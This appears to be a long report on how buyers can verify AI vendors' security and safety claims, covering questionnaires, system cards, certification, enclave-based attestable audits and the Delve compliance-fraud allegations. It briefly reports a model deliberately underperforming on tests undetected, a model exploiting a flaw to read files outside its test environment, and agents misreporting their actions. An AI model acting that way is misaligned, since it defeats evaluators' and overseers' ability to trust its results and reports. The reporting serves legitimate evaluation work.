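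Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested three models on 12 routine tasks, ten times each. The researchers work for the AI safety institutes of South Korea and Singapore. In one task, a customer asks about a late laptop and presses the agent for the supplier's name and prices, which it must not disclose. In the Singapore institute's runs of that task, two of the three models did everything required every time, but also broke at least one data-handling rule every time.

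The two institutes built their testing software separately, and this changed the results. On the six tasks that Singapore designed, one model was fully correct and fully safe in 58 percent of runs with Singapore's software and 35 percent with Korea's. Both institutes used the same scoring criteria and the same judge model. A buyer therefore learns little from a vendor's data leakage score unless the vendor also describes the test.

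Many vendors also rent their model from a developer and reach it over the internet, so its behavior can change without the vendor doing anything. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its comparison scores for models already on the market may come from later versions of those models and differ from the scores at launch. The vendor can't easily detect whether the model has been swapped. According to *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), attacking a model with test prompts can expose safety problems but can't verify that the provider is running the expected version.

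The vendor's own changes matter as much. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) certifies and insures AI agents. Its *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, lists events that should prompt new tests. These include changes to the model, its instructions, its document sources, its tools and permissions, and outside suppliers. By that list, adding the translation service should have prompted new tests.

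### Risks that common benchmarks leave untested

A vendor that can't inspect its model may offer the model's scores on public benchmarks as evidence of safety. These scores cover only some of the risks that regulators have named. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the AI Act, names 13 capabilities and 9 behavioral tendencies to assess in the most powerful models. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by which of these 22 items they test. The table shows ten of the items, and a question can count toward more than one.

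| Item in the Code of Practice | Benchmark questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Offensive hacking | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying, improving or modifying itself | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |
| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 |
| Conflict or poor coordination with other AI systems | 0 |

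Even the larger question counts can be misleading. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, where any wrong factual answer counts as a hallucination. Another 813 questions count as tests of alignment with human intentions, but most of them test knowledge of ethical theories.

The exact counts are uncertain because a model, Gemini, sorted the questions. On a sample of 597 questions, its agreement with human experts (kappa) was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies. Some of the paper's totals also differ slightly between tables. These errors are too small to change the overall pattern. The choice of benchmarks matters more, because Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks and did not study the tests that developers run privately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, has sections on automated AI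 research and on evading safeguards.

The gap is therefore mainly in tests that outsiders can easily repeat. A vendor has to rely on the developer's report for the most serious risks. Better coverage of the 22 items wouldn't help much with the hospital's question about patient records, because none of them is specifically about leaking personal data.

### Developers' safety reports also rely on models

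A developer usually describes its safety tests in a system card, a report published with a new model. A vendor may answer "Yes" and cite the card when asked whether anyone has tested its assistant for harmful output. But models also helped produce the evidence in the card.

OpenAI's *Evaluations hub* states that an "autograder", typically another language model, scores responses to its tests of disallowed content. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also used models to write the prompts in a fixed set of jailbreak tests, which try to get around a model's safety training. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to create training data, which makes it less likely that GPT-6 Astra had only learned to resist one attacker's style.

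Anthropic ran most of its evaluations in-house and used an automated audit to compare the new model's misaligned behavior with that of earlier models. It called the result of a test on political influence campaigns inconclusive, partly because the people the model tried to influence were simulated. The card also includes Claude's review of the alignment assessment.

People still did important parts of the work. Anthropic reports human-run biological and chemical evaluations and outside tests by the research organization METR. Another outside partner saw the model exploit a security flaw to read files beyond its test environment. Models had a large role in both companies' evidence, but there appears to be no published figure for the share of results that models scored. A vendor that attaches a system card therefore probably can't tell its buyer how much of the evidence a person checked.

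Apart from problems with scoring, a model may deliberately do badly on a test. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when told to do this, could do so without its monitors noticing. Because the model was following instructions, the finding does not mean that its published scores are wrong. But a low score on a test of dangerous abilities is weaker evidence than it seems that a model lacks those abilities.

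System cards also change after publication. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its earlier card for Claude Fable 5, which gave the alignment risk as "low" where the detailed section gave "very low". It also admitted describing a grading change that it had not yet made in the runs that produced the published scores. The September card for the next version put the risk at "low". OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on a health benchmark 19 days after publishing them. A vendor that saved the first version of a card in its document store may keep citing that version after it has been corrected.

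Even an accurate card covers only part of the product. AIUC points out that assessing the underlying model can't show whether a company has properly controlled its own deployment. AIUC makes its money from assessing deployments, but the patient records example supports its point. The vendor set up the assistant's database connection and permissions, so the developer couldn't have tested either.

### Evidence read from live settings

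A vendor can replace some written answers with readings from its own systems. To answer a question about whether the vendor encrypts all backups, for example, a script can list the backups in the vendor's cloud account, read the encryption setting of each, and return a dated result such as "41 of 42 encrypted". A model filling out the questionnaire would be much less likely to overlook the exception in that result than one in a 30-page policy.

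The US government is building this approach into FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for federal agencies. Its new process, FedRAMP 20x, uses Key Security Indicators, which are specific outcomes that a vendor must demonstrate. According to AWS, automated checks had to cover at least 70 percent of the indicators in the second pilot phase. For each indicator, the vendor must list what it will check (such as every employee with administrator access), the automated and manual checks, how often they run, and the current status, according to FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators*.

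One indicator in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) calls for vendors to make changes by redeploying version-controlled files where reasonable, rather than by editing live systems. An AI vendor that did this could keep a dated record of every change to the assistant's instructions or underlying model. A buyer could compare that record with the date of the last safety test.

Vendors may blur the difference between making paperwork machine-readable and checking that it is true. OSCAL, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language, is a standard format for security documents. According to Precision Federal (2026), a vendor using it writes its security plan as structured data instead of a thousand-page Word document. This helps software search and compare plans, but a person or a model can type a false statement into an OSCAL file as easily as into a spreadsheet. The conversion also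 takes work, and Schellman, an audit firm, calls machine-readable documentation the biggest bottleneck for most vendors moving from the older FedRAMP process.

A reading covers only the systems that the script checked. If the vendor keeps a second set of backups in an account that the script can't reach, "42 of 42 encrypted" would be true but misleading. FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* therefore requires assessors to examine the processes that produce the results, including whether those processes are complete. Checking settings also can't show how a language model will respond. A script could confirm that the hospital's assistant has access to only one patient's records at a time, but not that it gives that patient correct information.

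### Behavioral tests before a purchase

To learn how an assistant responds, someone has to use it. A buyer can do this on a small scale with a trial account, a few invented patients and a list of requests the assistant should refuse. Work by Baek and colleagues suggests ways to make such a test more reliable. They wrote narrow criteria, such as "No API keys were disclosed in any email" rather than "No sensitive information was disclosed". (An API key is a password that one program uses to access another.) They had the judge model inspect the emails an agent sent instead of relying on the agent's final message, and a review found agents whose claims did not match their actions. They also counted the runs in which an agent never reached the risky step, because an agent can't leak information by email if it never sends one.

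Vendors can instead hire an outsider to test their product. AIUC's certification, AIUC-1, has 51 requirements and typically takes four to eight weeks, according to Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*. The requirements cover hallucinations, unauthorized actions and the exposure of one customer's data to another, which is directly relevant to the hospital. AIUC first looks for gaps, and the vendor fixes them. AIUC then attacks the live product with test prompts, and an auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether to grant the certificate. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, and an auditor reviews everything again each year.

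*What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) likewise puts the fixes before the technical test. This order makes sense if the aim is to improve the product, but the system tested is then one that its vendor has just prepared. The quarterly results may be more informative, because they include whatever has gone wrong since.

Few detailed results have been published. ElevenLabs, a maker of AI voice agents, announced that its agents had undergone 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, but gave no pass rate. If the tests were evenly divided, each category had about 417. An agent that failed at random in 1 of every 500 conversations would have a 43 percent chance of completing 417 without a failure. Tests designed to provoke failures should reveal them more often than ordinary conversations do, but people outside the company can't tell how much more often without seeing the results.

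Limebear, who works for ElevenLabs, also reports that Immobiliare.it, an Italian property website, had an agent built on ElevenLabs' platform certified in four weeks. Setting up the tests took less than two hours of engineering time. The platform already meets up to 75 percent of the requirements for its customers. That saves duplicate work, but a buyer should ask which tests AIUC ran on the customer's own agent.

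Scope is the main thing to check on any such certificate. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, notes that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to certify, and with which tools and data. He advises buyers to find out which agent, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly retest. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that companies on its registry could add an AIUC-1 trustmark to their entries from June 2026. An entry can therefore show the trustmark, which is based on AIUC's tests of an agent, beside a Valid-AI-ted badge, which is based on a scored form.

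Test questions can also inherit errors from the vendor's documents. In a Singapore pilot, a testing firm examined an insurer's public road-safety chatbot (AI Verify Foundation, 2025). A language model wrote the questions for the basic accuracy test from the chatbot's own knowledge base. Such questions can show whether the chatbot misstates its sources, but not whether the sources are out of date. The firm also used questions based on outside material, which can catch some of those errors.

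### Proving which model took the test

A test report is worth little if the vendor tested one model and sells another. Hardware can help rule this out. Some processors can run a program in a secure enclave, a sealed area whose contents the computer's owner can't read or alter. The processor can also sign a record of which software is running there. Engineers call this record an attestation, but the processor produces it, unlike the attestations in a questionnaire, which are statements by people.

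Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to use enclaves for safety tests. The developer and the auditor first check the signed record to confirm that the enclave is running the software they agreed on. The developer then sends in its encrypted model, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test, so neither sees the other's secrets. The enclave runs the test and calculates a hash of each file, a short code that changes if the file changes in any way. It then signs a statement that links both hashes to the score and publishes it in a public log. When customers later use the model in another enclave, that enclave won't run the model unless its hash matches the one in the log.

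The researchers tried this with a small Llama model on three benchmarks, using 500 prompts for each. They had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave, which ran on an ordinary processor instead of the graphics processor (GPU) that language models normally use. In the table, tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

| | In the enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | Uncompressed model on a GPU |
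|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on exam questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic responses | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Running a test in the enclave costs about 48 times as much as running it on a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues give a figure of 21.7 times, but that compares the GPU with the ordinary processor outside the enclave. A test of 150,000 tokens would cost less than $9 but take almost 23 hours instead of about 12 minutes. The researchers expect an overhead of around five times with GPUs that support enclaves.

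Compressing the model creates a separate problem, because the enclave can prove that the compressed model came from the original but not that the two behave alike. Their exam scores differed by 7.5 points. If the vendor sells the original, the signed score is for the compressed version rather than the model being sold.

By November 2026 Google had tried a similar method on one of its commercial models. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave on an NVIDIA GPU. The nonprofit AVERI tested it with prompts that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The researchers put the computing overhead below 5 percent, citing a 2023 NVIDIA post. They found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

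The pilot still required trust in Google. Some of the model's code remained secret from AVERI, and Google's services signed and verified the enclave's record. The paper shows that a developer and an outside tester can keep their secrets from each other during a test, but it reports no scores, so a buyer learns nothing from it about how safe the model is.

Few vendors could get such proof today. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft Azure service that publishes the versions of the model, software and instructions it has approved, and lets outsiders verify them. But according to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI don't document any such service, and none of the four main providers in that survey offers NVIDIA's version through its ordinary interface. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also reports that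 current GPU enclaves don't support work spread over several GPUs, so they can't run the largest models.

Where it is available, the method may be most useful for detecting updates. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a service that compares the hashes of its model files with the expected ones before loading them. If a developer replaces the model, the hash changes, and the buyer knows that the old test result no longer applies. The hash can't show whether the new model is better or worse. The old result is also only as good as the test behind it, because a model gets the same kind of signature whether the test it passed was easy or hard.

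### Which check would reveal the false "No"

The vendor's answer to question 212 was false because its translation supplier's default terms allowed training on customers' messages. Behavioral tests would probably miss this. The assistant could handle every message perfectly while the supplier kept copies, and if a tester asked it about training, it would probably repeat the vendor's policy. The hospital could put an invented name into its test messages and later try to get the supplier's translation model to produce it. But a model may learn from a message without ever repeating a name from it, so a negative result would prove little. An AIUC-1 audit is more likely to find the problem because the standard requires vendors to vet their suppliers. It can do so only if the vendor includes the translation service in the audit's scope.

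Hardware proof of the assistant's model would also fail to show that the messages went to another company, even if every detail in the signed record was correct. An enclave could help if the supplier ran its translation model in one, using software that outsiders could inspect and that stored and forwarded nothing. The supplier then couldn't keep the messages, whatever its terms allowed. But the vendor can't build this alone, so the supplier would have to offer it.

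Reading the supplier's account settings would reveal the problem, but only if the engineer knew the account existed. A script that checks only the suppliers named in the vendor's documents would miss this one. It would be better to start with a record that the system creates automatically, such as a log of the outside services to which the assistant sends data. An engineer could compare that log with the vendor's list of suppliers, find the translation service, and then read its terms and settings.

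The vendor could then give the hospital a dated list of every service that receives patients' messages, with each service's training setting, and check the settings again every day. The list would show whether the vendor has opted out, but not what the supplier did with earlier messages or whether it honors the setting now. To check those, the hospital would need evidence from the supplier's own systems. Without it, both the vendor and the hospital are relying on the supplier's word.

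## What vendors, buyers and auditors gain from a clean answer

Nobody involved in the hospital's purchase would have gained much by finding the false answer to question 212. The vendor wanted the sale, and the hospital's reviewer wanted to finish the file. An auditor or a software company that raised the problem would have annoyed a paying client. If the translation supplier trains on the messages, the harm falls mostly on patients, who had no part in the review.

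### What each party wants

The vendor's sales team wants to close the deal. Scytale, which sells compliance software, ran billboards and an LED truck during New York Tech Week to warn startups that a prospect had just asked for a SOC 2 report they didn't have (Constantin, 2026, *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what's actually killing deals*). This is advertising, but it relies on startups recognizing the situation. An honest "partly" on a questionnaire invites more questions and delays the contract. A false "yes" avoids that delay, and any legal penalty comes later, if someone discovers it.

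The buyer wants to avoid a breach, but its reviewers face more immediate pressures. Colleagues waiting for the software will complain within days if the review delays it. A breach caused by a gap the reviewer missed may happen years later or never, and if it does happen, a file of clean answers shows that the reviewer asked the right questions. A bad answer means more work for the reviewer, who often lacks the power to stop the purchase.

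A vendor chooses and pays the accounting firm that examines it for a SOC 2 report. A firm that reports many exceptions may lose the client to a more lenient competitor. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, pollution auditors reported more truthfully when they depended less on the companies they audited. But accountants also risk losing their licenses and reputations if they are too lenient. The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, requires firms in its peer review program to have other accountants review their work every three years. Pearlman's *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms* points out that a new firm's first review is ordinarily due 18 months after it enrolls. A firm can therefore advertise that it is enrolled, and issue reports, before its first review.

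Companies that sell compliance software compete on speed. Dozens market tools for SOC 2 reports, and some promise compliance within weeks or even hours, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility*. They sell to vendors, so the buyers who rely on the reports have no say in which tool produced them. Some software companies also introduce vendors to auditors. An auditor that gets most of its clients this way has to keep both the software company and the vendor happy, which discourages slow, skeptical work.

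Most people in these jobs don't set out to deceive anyone. The incentives affect smaller decisions, such as whether to call the engineers about an account setting or run one more test on a Friday afternoon.

### Longer forms and less reading

Buyers may ask more questions when models write the answers. A buyer can add a question to a form once, but every vendor then has to answer it. When people wrote the answers, vendors complained about long forms and sometimes didn't return them, which gave buyers a reason to be selective. A vendor with an answering model has less reason to object to another hundred questions, and a buyer with a grading model can process the extra replies with almost no effort.

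People don't spend more time reading a longer form. A reviewer with four hours can give 2.4 minutes to each of 100 answers, but only 36 seconds to each of 400. The reviewer could read a few important answers closely and leave the rest to the model, which would be sensible if the model's errors fell mainly on unimportant questions.

No published data appear to show that this has happened. Showing it would take figures on how long forms were, and how many replies a person read, before and after vendors adopted language models. The 2020 and 2026 surveys of buyers aren't comparable enough to settle it. Several standard forms have added AI sections since 2024, but AI is a new source of risk, so buyers would probably have asked about it anyway. Answers that are easy to produce could even have the opposite effect. If buyers come to regard written answers as worthless, they may ask fewer questions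 and demand test results instead.

### The Delve allegations

The best-documented dispute over these incentives concerns Delve, a startup that sells software for obtaining SOC 2 reports and similar credentials. Two MIT dropouts founded it in 2023, and it reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). It advertised AI agents that would make companies compliant in days.

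On March 18, 2026, an anonymous writer who claimed to work for one of Delve's customers published *Delve*, a long attack alleging that the company produced the appearance of compliance without the substance (DeepDelver, 2026). The evidence came largely from a spreadsheet with links to customers' draft audit reports, which had been publicly accessible in late 2025. The writer and employees of other customers analyzed 575 files from the leak, including 494 SOC 2 reports.

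The text of the 494 reports was nearly identical. One sentence about security software appeared in 493 of them, and an ungrammatical sentence about security policies appeared in 492. A shared description might be harmless if the companies had similar systems, but the test results are harder to explain. All 259 Type II reports in the leak recorded that the auditor could not test how the company deletes a departing customer's data, because no customer had left. They also recorded no security incidents and no significant changes in key staff.

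If each company independently had a 95 percent chance of keeping all its customers during the period, the chance that all 259 would do so would be about 2 in a million. Even if each had a 99 percent chance, it would be only about 7 percent. Another result was plainly wrong. Every Type II report stated that the auditor could not test the control for maintaining cybersecurity insurance because there had been no cyber incidents.

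DeepDelver also alleged that the conclusions were written before the audits. Some drafts already contained the auditor's tests, results and final opinion, although the customer had not yet filled in its description, network diagram or signature. Spreadsheet rows containing meaningless text such as "sdf" had also produced reports, which suggests that a script filled in a template. DeepDelver compared drafts with final reports and found that only the auditor's digital signature had changed.

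The third allegation was that Delve supplied invented evidence. Its software offered ready-made minutes of board meetings, a list of ten risks, and responses to three imaginary security incidents. DeepDelver's company adopted the minutes although it had held no such meeting. According to DeepDelver, Delve also marked training and background checks as complete for employees who had completed neither.

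Price was part of the appeal. By DeepDelver's account, Delve first asked $15,000 for SOC 2, then came down to $6,000 with ISO 27001 certification and a 200-hour penetration test included. Even if everything else were free, $6,000 would pay only $30 an hour for the test. DeepDelver's company got an automated scan instead of the test.

DeepDelver's company submitted evidence it knew to be false and has an interest in blaming Delve. But DeepDelver published links to the leaked files, so others can check the claims about the files' wording. Readers can't tell from the files what the auditors did before they signed.

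### Delve's reply

Delve denies faking reports or evidence. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve says it collects customers' information, gives auditors access to the evidence and provides a draft report for customers to edit. It says licensed auditors then test the controls independently and issue the final report, and that customers can bring their own auditor or choose one from Delve's network. Delve attributes the similar wording to templates supplied by auditors and to standard sets of controls, which it says most modern compliance platforms use. It describes the ready-made minutes and policies as starting points that customers must revise.

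Standard templates could explain why hundreds of reports list the same controls, and perhaps why they describe them in the same words, but not why 259 companies had the same test results. Delve's reply also doesn't explain why a draft would contain an auditor's results before the customer had described its system. The auditors could have replaced this text after doing their own tests, but DeepDelver's comparison of drafts with final reports suggests they didn't.

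In a later, more apologetic post, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, chief executive Kaushik wrote that Delve had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". The company was removing some audit firms from its network, halting all automation that interacted with audits, and offering customers free repeat audits and penetration tests. These steps suggest that it saw problems in its audit process, but they are not an admission of fraud. Kaushik blamed the leak on an attacker who had bought the product under false pretenses to steal data for a smear campaign.

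### What is confirmed, and what is still in dispute

The spreadsheet was real. Kaushik told customers in a December 2025 email, which DeepDelver reproduced, that human error had made public a document with links to draft audit reports. In his later account of a cyberattack, he also treats the spreadsheet as Delve's own. Both sides agree that Delve supplied ready-made policies and minutes, but they disagree about whether it expected customers to submit them unchanged.

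The startup accelerator Y Combinator also dropped Delve from its program, as The Tech reported in April, and several customers announced moves to competitors, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. These decisions show a loss of confidence, but an investor or customer can leave to protect its reputation without knowing whether the allegations are true. One customer, Scape, maintained in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its security controls existed independently of Delve. That may well be true, because a company can be secure even if its compliance report is worthless.

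The central allegations remain unproven: that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions, that the auditors signed without testing, and that Delve's leaders knew. DevelopmentCorporate's *The Delve Whistleblower Files* describes a second round of accusations in late March, based on screenshots and videos from a person it identifies as a Delve employee. In May, Fortune's *Greenboard raises $15.5 million Series A to keep compliance from slowing down business* (2026) still referred to allegations.

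At least one federal lawsuit, *White and Beltran v. Mercor.io Corp.*, names Delve as a defendant. ComplianceHub.Wiki's *Five Lawsuits Mercor Data Breach Litigation Breakdown* lists it among five over a data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits contractors to train AI models. The plaintiffs' claims are allegations, so being named in the complaint doesn't establish anything about Delve's conduct. As of early December 2026, no court, regulator or professional body appears to have published a finding on whether the reports were fraudulent.

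According to Pearlman, whose employer sells vendor-risk software, the AICPA, the accountants' professional body, promised action against any members it found to have broken professional standards in work for a compliance company facing allegations. It has also told peer reviewers that a firm's SOC 2 engagements fail to meet professional standards if their reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical because the firm did not consider each client's risks, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. The leaked drafts appear to fit much of that description, but a reviewer would need the auditors' working papers to decide.

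The AICPA planned to extend its oversight of these peer reviews starting June 1, 2026, according to CertPro's *AICPA SOC 2 Guidance Peer Reviewers*. It is also revising the standards for such examinations, but Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* (2026) reported that no final version existed as of August 22. The main draft came out in February, before the Delve posts, so it can't have been a response to them. Probo, another compliance company, complained in *An open letter to AICPA and ISO accreditation bodies* (2026) that people had repeatedly reported bad audit firms and that none had faced meaningful discipline. Probo competes for the same customers, and it wrote the letter two days after the first post.

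### What the case shows about language models

Language models played little part in the alleged fraud. DeepDelver describes templates, forms with default answers and a script that inserted company names, and complains that the product had almost no working AI. If the account is accurate, a company could produce hundreds of misleading reports with ordinary software and auditors willing to sign them. A better language model, or a ban on using one, would not have changed those reports.

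The exception is a tool that DeepDelver's company used to fill out security questionnaires from large customers. It answered about 70 percent of the questions, drawing on the ready-made policies, which described safeguards the company didn't have. Its answers therefore included false claims that the company centrally managed its employees' devices, regularly practiced restoring its backups and had commissioned the 200-hour penetration test. By DeepDelver's account, dozens of answers were false, and the company sent them anyway because it wanted the deals.

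A careful human who trusted the policies would have written the same answers. The tool made them quick to produce, and the staff who knew they were wrong chose not to correct them. Kaushik later cited the 70 percent as evidence that Delve's AI worked, but that figure is the share of questions the tool answered, not the share it answered correctly. A vendor comparing products could easily make the same mistake.

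Some of DeepDelver's customers ticked a box without opening the company's SOC 2 report. Others asked for proof, including a penetration test report that did not exist. The company lost several deals while it tried to put real controls in place. One anonymous account can't show how common either reaction is, but here, asking for one document achieved more than the questionnaire had.

Language models could make a similar scheme harder to detect. DeepDelver found the pattern by searching for identical sentences, including their grammatical mistakes. A model could describe the same imaginary controls in 494 different ways, with varied test results and plausible exceptions. An investigator would then have to check whether the claims were true, since comparing the wording would reveal little. Nothing in the leaked reports suggests that Delve used a model this way.

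### Why a badge can attract the wrong vendors

A genuine certificate can be a sign that its holder is less trustworthy. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), the economist Benjamin Edelman compared websites with and without trust seals, using safety ratings based on problems such as spam and harmful downloads. Sites certified by TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified sites. This held even among complex commercial sites. Sites with a seal from BBBOnline, which had somewhat stricter requirements, were slightly more trustworthy than others.

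Edelman's explanation was adverse selection, which happens when an offer appeals most to the people it suits least. A well-known, honest site has little need for a seal, while a dubious one has much to gain from looking respectable. If the issuer checks little, dubious sites get seals and make up an unusually large share of certified sites, even if the seal doesn't make any site worse.

Suppose a market has 1,000 AI vendors, 900 careful and 100 careless, and that 20 percent of the careful vendors and half of the careless ones apply for a badge. That makes 180 careful applicants and 50 careless ones. The table shows the results of a check that passes everyone and of one that rejects 90 percent of the careless applicants and none of the careful ones.

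| | Careless vendors among those with a badge | Careless vendors among those without |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone passes | 50 of 230 (22%) | 50 of 770 (6%) |
| Nine in ten careless applicants fail | 5 of 185 (3%) | 95 of 815 (12%) |

With the lax check, a buyer would do better to choose a vendor without a badge. Careless vendors in this example are two and a half times as likely as careful ones to apply, so the badge is a good sign only if careless applicants pass less than 40 percent as often as careful ones.

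AI badges have some of the features that produced Edelman's result. Vendors decide whether to apply, and Valid-AI-ted allows retries, which narrow the gap between careful and careless vendors' pass rates. Badges that involve an outside audit or tests of the live product should be harder for careless vendors to get, if the examiner is willing to fail them.

Other features make adverse selection less likely. Microsoft and Zendesk, the first to reach Level 2 of the Cloud Security Alliance's AI program, were already well known. Business buyers can also read the published answers and ask for more, whereas the seals Edelman studied were aimed at consumers who would rarely investigate. If buyers start to require a badge, careful vendors will have to apply too. That would remove most of the adverse selection, but if nearly everyone passed, the badge would no longer help buyers choose between vendors.

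Edelman's data are about two decades old, and the ratings he used covered more than the privacy practices that TRUSTe certified. No published study appears to have made the same comparison for AI badges. A researcher could do so by testing products from vendors with and without badges, matched by size and product type. Adverse selection is a good reason to be wary of badges that are easy to get, but there is no evidence yet that AI badge holders are worse than other vendors.

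### The case for automating the answers

Automation helps honest vendors. A company whose sales staff each write their own answers will contradict itself, and a shared store of approved answers can prevent that. When a control changes, one correction to the store can fix every future form. Buyers also benefit. More than a quarter of vendors currently never reply to assessments, and making forms easier to answer should reduce that number.

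It can also free specialists for harder work. Someone who no longer has to keep explaining the password policy could spend the afternoon finding out which outside services receive customer data. But a manager could instead expect that person to complete three times as many forms. Software companies tend to report savings instead of accuracy. Greenboard's founder told Fortune that 88 percent of its customers dropped several older compliance products after switching, which shows that they found the product convenient but not that their records were more accurate.

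Small vendors may have the most to gain. At 5 to 15 hours per questionnaire, ten a month would take 50 to 150 hours. A large company with a compliance team can manage that, but it is a serious burden for a startup with five employees. Without automation, buyers may end up choosing vendors for their ability to handle paperwork, and a small company with good security could lose to a large one with worse security and more staff.

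But small, honest vendors also compete with small, dishonest ones. DeepDelver's company spent about 4 hours, plus 2 hours per employee, becoming compliant through Delve, and more than 200 hours when it later did the work properly. For a company of ten people, that is about 24 hours compared with more than 200. If buyers can't tell the two results apart, the extra work wins the careful company no extra sales. Automation that collects real evidence, such as the encryption setting of every backup, would reduce this disadvantage by making the proper work faster. Buyers can also reduce it by asking for a recent record that only a vendor that did the work would have.

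## What a false answer costs the organization that gives it

A vendor that thinks only about money will avoid a false answer if the expected penalty is greater than the gain:

chance of detection × penalty > gain

Suppose a false answer would earn a vendor $200,000 in profit, and getting caught would cost it $2 million in damages, legal fees and lost customers. Lying is then profitable on average if the chance of getting caught is below 10 percent, because $200,000 is a tenth of $2 million. That chance includes only cases where detection leads to the full $2 million loss. A buyer that discovers the lie and quietly lets the contract lapse costs the vendor far less.

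Many vendors would answer honestly whatever their chance of being caught. For the rest, that chance matters, but nobody can say whether it is above or below 10 percent, because there appear to be no published figures on how often buyers detect false answers.

### How language models change the odds

A vendor usually gives the same answer to many buyers, and any of them might discover that it is false. Suppose a false answer earns the vendor $200,000 across 40 buyers, and each buyer independently has a 0.5 percent chance of discovering it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.995^40, or about 18 percent, so the vendor loses money on average if discovery costs it more than about $1.1 million. If lenient grading models send fewer answers to a person and halve each buyer's chance to 0.25 percent, the overall chance falls to about 9.5 percent and the break-even cost rises to about $2.1 million.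 The overall chance would fall further if the buyers used similar models, which tend to miss the same errors.

Machine drafting may also reduce the number of witnesses to a false answer. A salesperson who asks an engineer whether the company tests its backups also lets the engineer know what the company is about to tell customers, so the engineer can object or report the company later. When a model drafts the answer from a policy, nobody asks the engineer. This could matter a great deal in US government contracting, where most settlements over false cybersecurity claims start with a private whistleblower's lawsuit, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

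Language models could raise the chance of detecting a false answer by comparing what a vendor tells different buyers. A model could find conflicts, such as two different deadlines for deleting data, among hundreds of forms that no person would have time to read. But someone would first have to pool the forms. That could be a group of buyers, a public registry or an investigator with the power to demand documents.

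Comparison also catches only inconsistent answers. The company with the translation supplier had answered "no" on eleven earlier forms, so a model comparing them would detect no inconsistency. A vendor that keeps all its approved answers in one place will contradict itself less often, whether or not the answers are true.

### An insurance application

One of the best-known disputes over a false answer on a form arose from an application for cyber insurance. International Control Services (ICS), an Illinois electronics manufacturer with 150 employees, according to Taft's *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims*, applied to Travelers for coverage. Its chief executive signed the application and a separate attestation about multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from a phone. According to Health-ISAC's *Hacking Health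 Care* (2022), Travelers alleged in a court filing that ICS had confirmed that it used multi-factor authentication for remote access, among other things.

Travelers issued the policy in April 2022. Reed Smith (2022) put its value at $1 million. Ransomware hit ICS in May. Travelers then found that ICS used multi-factor authentication to protect its firewall but not its server or other systems, according to Browne Jacobson. *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (Insurance Journal, 2022) reported that Travelers sued in July to cancel the policy and said it would not have issued it had it known.

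Seven weeks later, the two sides agreed to treat the policy as "null and void, from its inception", with no coverage for any past or future claim, according to Insurance Journal (2022). ICS lost its insurance when it needed it. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the application was false.

If Travelers was right, the answer was partly true, because ICS did use multi-factor authentication somewhere. An answering model could easily make the same mistake if it read a sentence such as "We use multi-factor authentication" in a policy and answered with an unqualified "yes".

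Insurance also differs from most purchases in how false answers are discovered. An insurer has a strong reason to investigate when a customer makes a large claim, so a false answer may have no consequences for years and then cost the organization the whole payout after an attack.

### False claims for government money

Under the US False Claims Act, the government can recover three times its losses, plus penalties, from a company that knowingly makes false claims for payment. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and receive a share of the money.

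LOGZONE, a logistics company in Alabama, had two Navy contracts that required it to follow a federal security standard, NIST SP 800-171. The contracts also required it to report a score for its own compliance, according to Cohen Seglias' *Contractor Settles False Claim Allegations Over Cybersecurity Violations*. Government assessors later scored the company −170 on a scale from −203 to 110. Arnold & Porter's *Not So Perfect* (2026) calls the difference between the self-reported and assessed scores "dramatic".

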